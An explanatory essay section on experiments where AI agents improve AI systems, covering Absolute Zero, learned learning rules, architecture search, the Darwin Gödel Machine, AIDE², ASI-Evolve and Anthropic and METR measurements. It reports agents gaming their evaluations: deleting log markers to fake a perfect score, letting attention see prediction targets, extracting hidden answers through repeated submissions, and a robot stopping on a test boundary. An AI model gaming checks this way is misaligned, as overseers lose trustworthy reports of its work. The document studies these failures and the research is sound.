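R1-Zero still needed questions supplied by people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed these too by having the model both propose programming problems and solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model has to work out the output, a possible input or the program from the other two. A Python interpreter runs the proposed code to make sure that the problem is valid and to check the solution.

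The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on q, the share of attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − q if q is between 0 and 1, and 0 if q is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right in one attempt out of eight, 0.125 for one it gets right in seven out of eight, and nothing for an impossible or trivial problem. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy to bring much reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

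The resulting models scored an average of 1.8 points higher in mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples. Although they were trained only on programming, two models with seven billion weights improved their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. More conventional training on code raised mathematics scores by an average of only 0.65 points.

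The "zero" in the name means that people supplied no problems, but they did supply the three kinds of task, the reward formulas, the Python checker and a model already trained on human text. The method helped larger starting models more, adding 5.7 points to a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also report that one version, built on a Llama model, occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". This is weak evidence of danger, since it happened only occasionally and with one starting model. But no person wrote the problems the model practised on, and writing them would have given people at least some idea of what it was practising.

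### Searching for the learning rule

People wrote the learning rules for all of these systems. Other researchers search for the rule automatically, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent practises in some environment while a candidate rule U updates its weights. In the outer loop, a search scores U by how well the trained agents perform, and then tries to improve it:

inner loop: new w = U(old w, the agent's experience)

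outer loop: choose U to make the average of G(final w) as high as possible

G is the reward that an agent collects once it has finished training, and the average covers many environments and many random starting weights.

AutoML-Zero, which Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, evolved complete machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations, mostly on small image-recognition tasks. The search discovered two-layer neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight contributes to an error. It also found several more recent techniques, such as averaging the weights from different points in training. People had already invented these techniques, and the programs were tiny by modern standards, but nobody had written the techniques into the search.

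Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave their search more human help. Each candidate learning algorithm was a formula with at most 20 operations, written in a language that people had designed and that included ready-made neural networks. The search kept a population of 300 formulas. It repeatedly picked 25 at random, copied the best one with a single change, and discarded the oldest formula in the population. It evaluated roughly 20,000 formulas in about 72 hours on 300 processors. The search stopped testing any formula that failed to teach an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart.

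With pole-balancing and a simulated moon landing as its two training tasks, the search arrived at temporal-difference learning:

loss = (Q(s, a) − [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)])²

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get after taking action a in situation s. The formula compares that estimate with the reward r that the agent receives plus its best estimate one step later, in situation s′. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. The search reproduced this textbook rule when the researchers used two training tasks. When they used pole-balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount, because nothing in that task required it.

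The search did better when it began with human work. Starting from DQN, an existing algorithm that already uses this formula, raised final performance in training by 40%. One of the new formulas, DQNReg, adds a small penalty for high estimates:

loss = 0.1 · Q(s, a) + δ²

where δ is the difference inside the brackets of the earlier formula. Although the search had used only simple tasks without images, DQNReg beat three human-designed algorithms on all four Atari games in a comparison. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, against 44,127 for the best of the three. Byrnes is right that one formula is a small part of a large human-written system, but this one was a useful improvement that people had not written.

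*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removed the human concept of future reward from the learning algorithm. Its agents output 30 numbers with no assigned meaning, and a neural network, the Learned Policy Gradient, determined what those numbers should predict and how to use them. The outer search trained this network on three families of toy problems, such as collecting objects on a grid. The numbers came to encode expected future reward over both short and long periods. A version given that concept at the start did worse on the toy problems.

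The learned rule also worked on Atari games, which the search had never used, and scored above human level on 14 of them. It beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, on most of the toy problems and a few Atari games, but A2C was better on Atari overall. People had carefully designed the toy problems, and adding ones with long delays before a reward greatly improved the results on Atari. People also chose the network's structure and added several stabilising terms, without which training often failed.

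The 2025 *Nature* study that Lehman discusses came from the same line of research. Oh and colleagues replaced the toy problems with complex ones, including the Atari games, and used far more computation. The rule they found beat all existing rules on the Atari benchmark, including MuZero's, whereas machine-found rules five years earlier had trailed a standard human-designed algorithm. The new rule also did well on some unfamiliar tests.

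Some of these rules are much easier to understand than others. DQNReg fits on one line, and Co-Reyes and colleagues worked out that it helps by preventing overestimates. The Learned Policy Gradient is a network of about 200,000 weights. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways of finding rules and rated neural-network rules almost impossible to interpret, but the best when a rule has many inputs. They also asked a language model, o3-mini, to propose rules as code. It needed tens of attempts, compared with thousands for evolution, and explained its proposals in plain words. But it required a good human-made algorithm to start from and failed badly on a rule with many unfamiliar inputs. Language models have improved greatly since o3-mini, so those failures are poor evidence about current ones. The trade-off between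 power and readability is harder to dismiss, because a developer who switches to a better rule that nobody can read loses some understanding of how the system learns.

Both early teams expected their work to change what researchers do. Instead of designing algorithms, researchers might design the search language, as Co-Reyes and colleagues thought, or build sets of environments, as Oh and colleagues thought.

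### Searching for the architecture

In neural architecture search, the outer loop proposes a layout, trains a network with it and uses the resulting accuracy to guide the next proposal. Zoph and Le at Google made the method famous in 2016 by testing 12,800 layouts for recognising small pictures. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly better than the strongest comparable human design.

Later methods needed much less computation, but some of their apparent success was not due to the methods themselves. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar compared them with random search, which tries layouts at random and keeps the best. On two standard tasks, one in language and one in images, random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method at the time. A version of random search that shared weights between candidates to save computation did even better. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found that the leading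 methods did about as well on average as random selection.

Random search could compete because people had already excluded most of the bad layouts. A typical search fills in a small block with a handful of connections, choosing each operation from a short menu of ones that researchers know to work well. People also decide how many copies of the block to stack and how to train the result. Almost any choice from that menu gives a decent network. The chance that at least one of n random picks falls in the best 5% of layouts is

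1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is already about 95% for 60 picks. If the best layouts are only slightly better than the average one, a clever search has little left to gain.

AutoML-Zero's search, by contrast, could combine basic operations in almost any way, and nearly all the combinations were useless. Random search did far worse than evolution. Comparing a search with random choice in the same space is therefore a good test of how much knowledge came from the people who defined the space. They contributed most of it if the two do about equally well, but if random choice fails and the search succeeds, the search found something they had not made easy to find.

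This is why removing a human choice often moves the human contribution elsewhere. An engineer who no longer picks the layout instead decides which layouts are possible. But the amount of human input can still shrink. A list of basic arithmetic operations contains far less knowledge of neural networks than a list of proven components, and one set of training environments can produce a rule that works on many tasks the environments' designers never considered.

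### Which choices people kept

The table sets these systems against the nine points of choice in making an AI system.

| Point of choice | AlphaGo Zero and MuZero | R1-Zero and Absolute Zero | Searches for learning rules | Architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People | People |
| Architecture | People | People | Mostly people; the search in AutoML-Zero | The search, from a menu people wrote |
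| Learning rule | People | People | The search, within a form or language people designed | People |
| Data | The program's own games | Human text, then the model's own answers | Mostly the agents' own experience | Collections that people assembled |
| Feedback or reward | The result of the game | Automatic checks that people designed | Rewards in environments people chose | A test score people chose |
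| Training environment | People | People for R1-Zero; the model, within three task types, for Absolute Zero | People | People |
| Code | People | People | People, apart from the rule itself | People |
| Which version to keep | Mostly automatic | People, who preferred the more readable R1 | Automatic scores, then people picked rules to study | Automatic scores |
| When to stop and whether to release | People | People | People | People |

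Automatic methods matched or beat the best human results in several of these rows. People still set the goal in every case. Each experiment removed only one or two ingredients while experts handled the rest, so these successes don't guarantee that a system could do without all of them at once. When a self-play run or a rule search failed, a person could notice and redesign it.

In 2026, work at Anthropic began to fill the gap for code, and the freest setting of *RSI-Env* began to fill the gap for the goal. Language-model agents that rewrite code can also change the data, the learning rule and the architecture within a single project, so researchers can use them to test what happens when people hand over several choices at once.

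## Experiments in which AI agents improve AI systems

Since 2025, several groups have assigned language-model agents to improve AI systems and compared the results with what people had achieved. The agents write ordinary code, so unlike the earlier searches, they are not limited to a predefined set of options. They can also read the logs to find out why an idea failed.

### The loop

Most of these experiments use the same procedure:

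1. The agent reads the current best version of a system, usually with notes on earlier attempts.
2. It writes a change to the code, the data or the training method.
3. A computer runs the changed version.
4. A scoring program turns the result into a number.
5. The new version replaces the old one if its score is higher. Some systems also store the losers, in case they prove useful later.
6. The loop repeats until the time or money runs out.

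Somebody has to supply the first version and the scoring program, and people supplied both in all the experiments below. The scoring program matters more because it defines what counts as an improvement. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement works best where the score is most trustworthy. They rank formal proof checkers as the most trustworthy and a model's opinion of its own work as the least.

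AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this type. Language models edit a program, and an automatic test scores each edit. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) credits it with the first improvement in 56 years on a famous method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks calculate with. It also improved the scheduling of work in data centres and the code that runs the transformer's attention mechanism on chips, so some of its discoveries make AI development cheaper.

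AlphaEvolve's tasks gave fast, clear feedback. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and a computer can check a solution almost instantly. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.6359, and three later systems reached 2.6360. Xu and colleagues point out that each trial changed only one function or a short piece of code. Testing a new way to train a language model, by contrast, can take hundreds of hours of chip time, and the results may be better on some measures and worse on others.

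### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to the agent itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proofs that are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so this version tests each change instead. It starts from one coding agent, consisting of a language model with fixed weights and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. At each step the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies logs of its attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to create a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

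After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were sensible engineering, such as viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, or writing several solutions and ranking them.

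The gains partly carried over to other tasks. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), which collects the published results, notes that the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Implementation details also mattered a great deal. Of two agents that tried to add finer control over editing, one scored 23.3% on SWE-bench and the other 40.5%.

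People wrote the first agent, chose the tests, and set the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. The agents could not change those rules. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tests gets better at improving itself.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and they detected such claims by looking for markers in the logs. One agent gamed this test by removing the markers and got a perfect score.

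Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to prevent this by hiding the score that decides which agents survive. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, and it sees a public score as it goes. It stops when it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and sees a grade based on data that the first agent never sees:

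grade = average, over all tasks, of the private score of the solution the agent hands in

A rewrite is kept only if its grade is higher than the best so far. All the agents have the same budget, so a better grade has to come from a better way of working.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and seven survived. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. People at the same company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing a commercial agent, which scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four outside tests that were not used in the selection. One of these covered weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks.

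The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into most of its prompts. The final agent maintained several strategies and, every five steps, tried a different one on the best solution so far. Its prompts contained a short summary instead of the full history, which made them about 50 times shorter on two of the outside tests.

The final agent also cheated less, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to write fast code for chips and counted how often the code did well in an isolated speed test without a matching benefit in real training. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the first agent and 32% for the last. The commercial agent's rate was 39%, only about three cases more than the last agent's. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the decline in cheating, and they describe the new agents as complex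 and hard to interpret.

One rewrite fixed a scoring script that had been crashing on every test whenever a single test failed. The repair was useful, but it also meant that the agent could change part of its own evaluation, and nothing in the loop guaranteed that it would use that access only for repairs.

The commercial agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, so the improver did not change. The run was therefore not recursive in Liu and colleagues' sense, despite the paper's title.

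### Agents that redesign training

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed the software around a model but not its weights. Xu and colleagues built ASI-Evolve to work on the model itself, in three separate projects on architecture, training data and learning rules. They extended the usual loop with a library of notes from human research, which the agent consults before each proposal, and an analyser, which reads the full logs of each experiment and writes a short lesson for later rounds.

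The architecture project looked for a form of attention that needs less computation. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the length of a text makes the computation for attention about four times as large. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design in which the computation only doubles. Over 1,773 rounds, the system generated 1,350 candidates and tested them in very small networks, then tried the promising ones at about 17 times the size. At that larger size, 105 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at a still larger size. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a leading human design.

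Most of that advantage came from tests that the search had already used. The best new architecture beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests (57.28 against 55.76), but by only 0.25 on six tests the search had not used (44.99 against 44.74). Another of the five architectures beat DeltaNet by 0.66 on those six tests. The improvement therefore looks real but smaller than the headline figure.

The other two projects produced larger gains. In the second, the system wrote rules for cleaning a collection of web text, and a model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for a model trained on the original. In the third, the system tried to improve GRPO, the learning rule that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Ten of its rules beat GRPO on a small model, and three of those still clearly beat it on a larger one. The best raised the score on one set of competition problems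 from 67.5 to 80.0.

Human research contributed many of the ideas. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of all the architectures to the library of human papers and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed 10.1% as new. Among the 105 successful architectures, the share from the system's own experiments rose to 44.8% and the share classed as new fell to 6.6%. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans". He sees the system as a fast collaborator that shifts people's work from solving problems to defining them.

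*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes a search with fewer restrictions. A language model could propose any idea it could put into words. It then turned the idea into code, and a cluster of chips ran the experiment and returned the result. In each new batch, some ideas combined earlier successes, and the rest had to differ from anything tried before.

One task was to post-train a small model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time. The starting recipe, which used GRPO, reached 48.0% accuracy, and the search raised this to 69.4%. Students in a Stanford course had worked on the same problem, and the best reached 68.8%. The winning model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found a simpler learning rule that worked better than GRPO in this setting, then gained most of the remaining improvement by tuning the settings. Yang scored each idea by its highest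 accuracy at any point in training, on the same questions that the search used to pick winners. This makes the 69.4% somewhat too high, and a lead of 0.6 points over the best student is too small to mean much.

People did far better than the search on the second task, taken from the public contest to train a small language model quickly. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. Contestants had been building on one another's work for well over a year, while the search ran for ten rounds. Even so, this is good evidence that accumulated human engineering still had a large advantage over the models of late 2025.

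Yang also tested whether the search did better than independent guesses. With GPT-5 proposing the ideas, it beat the best of an equal number of ideas generated independently, so the model was making some use of earlier results. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving steadily over successive rounds. During development, the models also repeatedly inflated their scores by altering the attention mechanism so that the network could see the text it was supposed to predict, until Yang changed the evaluation to prevent this.

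### Anthropic's two tests

On a similar task, AI models overtook people at speeding up training code. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026.

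Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less complete because it includes the time a person needs to achieve a fourfold speedup, but not the speedup a team could achieve in a month.

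In the second test the agents had to come up with research ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

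gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct answers. If the strong model instead learns from the weak teacher and gets 64.6% right, it has recovered 23% of the 20-point gap. If it gets 79.4% right, it has recovered 97%.

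Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, because they could invent new methods and had far more working hours, while the researchers were tuning known methods. But the agents did devise and test the methods that produced their result.

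People helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. When Wen and colleagues gave more detailed help by imposing a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did worse than when they planned their own work.

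The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only one method there and scored it in a simple way, which may partly explain the failure. But the result is consistent with a general weakness of the agents, which tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were working with.

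The agents also exploited the scoring. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring service by submitting their predictions, changing one, and submitting again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. They used this method on the questions they were least sure about.

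None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers detected and disqualified the offending entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work, which was too low to be practical. Under higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions.

Anthropic chose this problem because it is unusually easy to automate, with one objective measure of success. Most safety research has nothing comparable.

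### What people still supplied

| Experiment | Starting point, supplied by people | What the agents changed | Score, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A simple coding agent and a trained model | The agent's own tools and working methods | Coding tasks passed |
| AIDE² | A simple research agent, and a stronger one to rewrite it | The research agent's code | Private results on a set of AI tasks |
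| ASI-Evolve | DeltaNet, web text and GRPO, with notes from human papers | Architecture, data cleaning and learning rule, in separate projects | Test results, partly combined with an AI judge's opinion |
| Yang's search | Working training code for two tasks | Anything in the training method | Accuracy, or prediction error after a fixed time |
| Anthropic's speed test | Slow but correct training code | The code | Running time, with correctness checks |
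| Weak-to-strong test | Two trained models, data and vague directions | The training method | Share of the gap recovered |

These experiments are strong evidence that AI agents, and not only people, can direct a search. Given a fixed goal, agents proposed hypotheses, diagnosed failures and sometimes beat experts. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the failures are weaker evidence about current AI than the successes. But people still supplied the starting point and the score in every experiment, and agents repeatedly found ways to raise the score without doing what people wanted.

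### Does the improver improve?

A better agent at the end of a run doesn't prove that the improvement process itself has got better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined how often researchers test for this. It covers 114 studies, posted up to mid-October 2026, in which an AI system takes part in an improvement loop. Of the 90 that describe their own work as recursive self-improvement, 60% tested the final product on tasks that weren't used to select it. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

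Repeated runs and independent tests matter because a loop can appear to make progress by luck. Suppose AIDE²'s 99 rewrites had all been exactly as good as the original, with grades that differed only through random noise. The second version graded would have a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of "improvements" would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

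The real run accepted seven rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that AIDE² improved. Its results on the four outside tests are much stronger evidence, because noise in the selection grade can't explain them.

Some loops in the audit made no real progress. In one robotics project, the system accepted a change only after it had passed several tests, yet after 123 rounds the robot had never completed its target task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

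Researchers need what the auditors call a swap test to find out whether the improver itself has got better. For example, an agent's original improvement procedure might take it from version A, which scores 40, to version B, which scores 50. The agent then revises the procedure, and the revised procedure raises its score from 50 to 65.

| | Starting from version A | Starting from version B |
|---|---|---|
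| Original procedure | gains 10 points | not tried |
| Revised procedure | not tried | gains 15 points |

The revised procedure seems better, but version B may have been easier to improve. A swap test runs both procedures on identical copies of version B with the same budget. If the original procedure also gains 15 points, the revision didn't help. If it gains only 8, the revised procedure is 7 points better, at least when starting from version B.

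Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have produced a better improvement procedure, and 23 of those make some relevant comparison. Only four run a swap test with equal budgets. One of these, on a system named MetaRSI, found that the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Another found that a self-improved procedure helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models.

More often, researchers compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50% on SWE-bench when the improver could change and 39% when it was fixed. This is good evidence that letting the agent modify itself helped over the whole run, but it doesn't show that later agents are better improvers than earlier ones. The two runs produced different agents along the way, so their improvers had different agents to work on.

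The audit has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first reading of every study, and people who independently checked a random sample disagreed with it fairly often. Their corrections made the field look worse, with only 45% of the self-described recursive studies in the sample having used fresh tasks and 14% having checked repeated runs. The audit also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, so it leaves out similar work under other names and anything companies keep private. Studies that lacked a test would not necessarily have failed it.

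Srikanth and colleagues tested whether AIDE² had produced a better improver. They took the best agent from the first half of the main run and used it in the outer loop in place of the human-built commercial agent. Each improver had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the agent AIDE² had discovered and 0.782 for the commercial agent. With so few runs, either could be the better improver, and they judged the extra runs needed to settle the question too expensive.

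## How much people still direct at AI companies

AIDE² worked on a fixed set of tasks for eight days, whereas agents at AI companies work all year on the next commercial model. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both released detailed figures in 2026, but both have reasons to make their models look capable. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

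### Code and staff output

Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote only a few per cent of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic released a coding agent called Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude's share had passed 80%. Anthropic calls this figure cautious because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

The share of code that AI writes can differ greatly from the share of the work it does. Suppose an engineer writes 100 important lines a week, then asks an agent for 400 lines of extra tests and throwaway tools. AI has written 80% of the code, but the engineer still does the core work by hand. In 2025 a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this point about reports that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. He guessed that engineers were less than twice as productive as a result, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code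 with very little value.

Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI is very likely the main cause of the increase. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster once Claude could work alone for longer.

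In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

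Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save four years of research time.

### An outside estimate

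The most useful outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

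That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where AI needs the least direction. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

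The company's public and private statements also differed. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The two versions are consistent, but the public one sounds much more reassuring. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

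A doubling in the pace of progress is much smaller than an eightfold increase in code. It also doesn't show who directed the work, because people at a faster laboratory could be making every decision or very few.

### Who supplies the goal and who supplies the method

Anthropic says that people still set the goals in engineering but no longer need to specify how to reach them. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

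In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks changed over time, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

Anthropic later tried to measure directly the share of AI research and development that AI performs. This is one of three measurements in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from none in February, and that about 90% of the work involved "collaboration" with Claude. The 90% presumably includes the 26%.

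These terms match a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each by how far AI has automated it.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups and polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
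| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In the quarter of the work that AI "leads," a person still makes the request and approves the result. But moving from a rating of 3 to 4 removes many of the small decisions through which a person would learn how the system works. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective.

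Ordinary users of Claude Code divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agent work had totalled less than human work.

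eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total.

OpenAI's other figures show how much direction the agents needed. In the most recent six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That figure is weaker evidence of human direction than it looks, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the code for the next one takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

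Attendance at help sessions inside the company is a small piece of evidence, but it is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Several teams had held these sessions regularly for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had apparently started asking agents instead of colleagues.

Anthropic and OpenAI may not be typical. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved code that the company uses to develop AI, but that doesn't show how its researchers divide the rest of their work with machines. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, researchers in China have proposed a five-level scale leading to "the last AI built by humans". People direct most of the development at the lower levels and very little at the top. The scale shows what the researchers are aiming for, but it doesn't measure what Chinese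 companies have achieved.

### A test of research taste

If people's remaining contribution is judgement, the most relevant evidence is a test of it. Anthropic looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model had done badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray before it recovered. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

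Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic then ran the test on 127 other moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The choice of moments explains much of the gap between 64% and 20%. Even if two researchers are equally good, the second will usually look better when compared at moments where the first went wrong, and will look worse when compared against the first one's best decisions. So neither figure shows how often a model would beat a researcher on an ordinary day.

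A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mix. Suppose that a share d of all decisions are detours, that the rest are strong choices, and that the same model scores 64% on one group and 20% on the other. Then

share of decisions where the model does better = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model does better 24% of the time. It reaches 50% only if about 68% of decisions are detours, and researchers who took detours that often would get very little done. Many real decisions belong to neither group, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the researchers still had better judgement overall in early 2026.

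The AI judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The second set of moments was a check on this, and it rules out a judge that always prefers Claude, but not one with a milder preference. Hindsight may also have affected the judgments, because the judge was shown what happened after the researcher's choice, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. Almost any alternative looks good beside a choice that led to a detour, whereas the researcher's choice at a strong moment had already worked. Hindsight therefore probably exaggerates both results, in the model's favour at detours and in the researcher's at strong moments.

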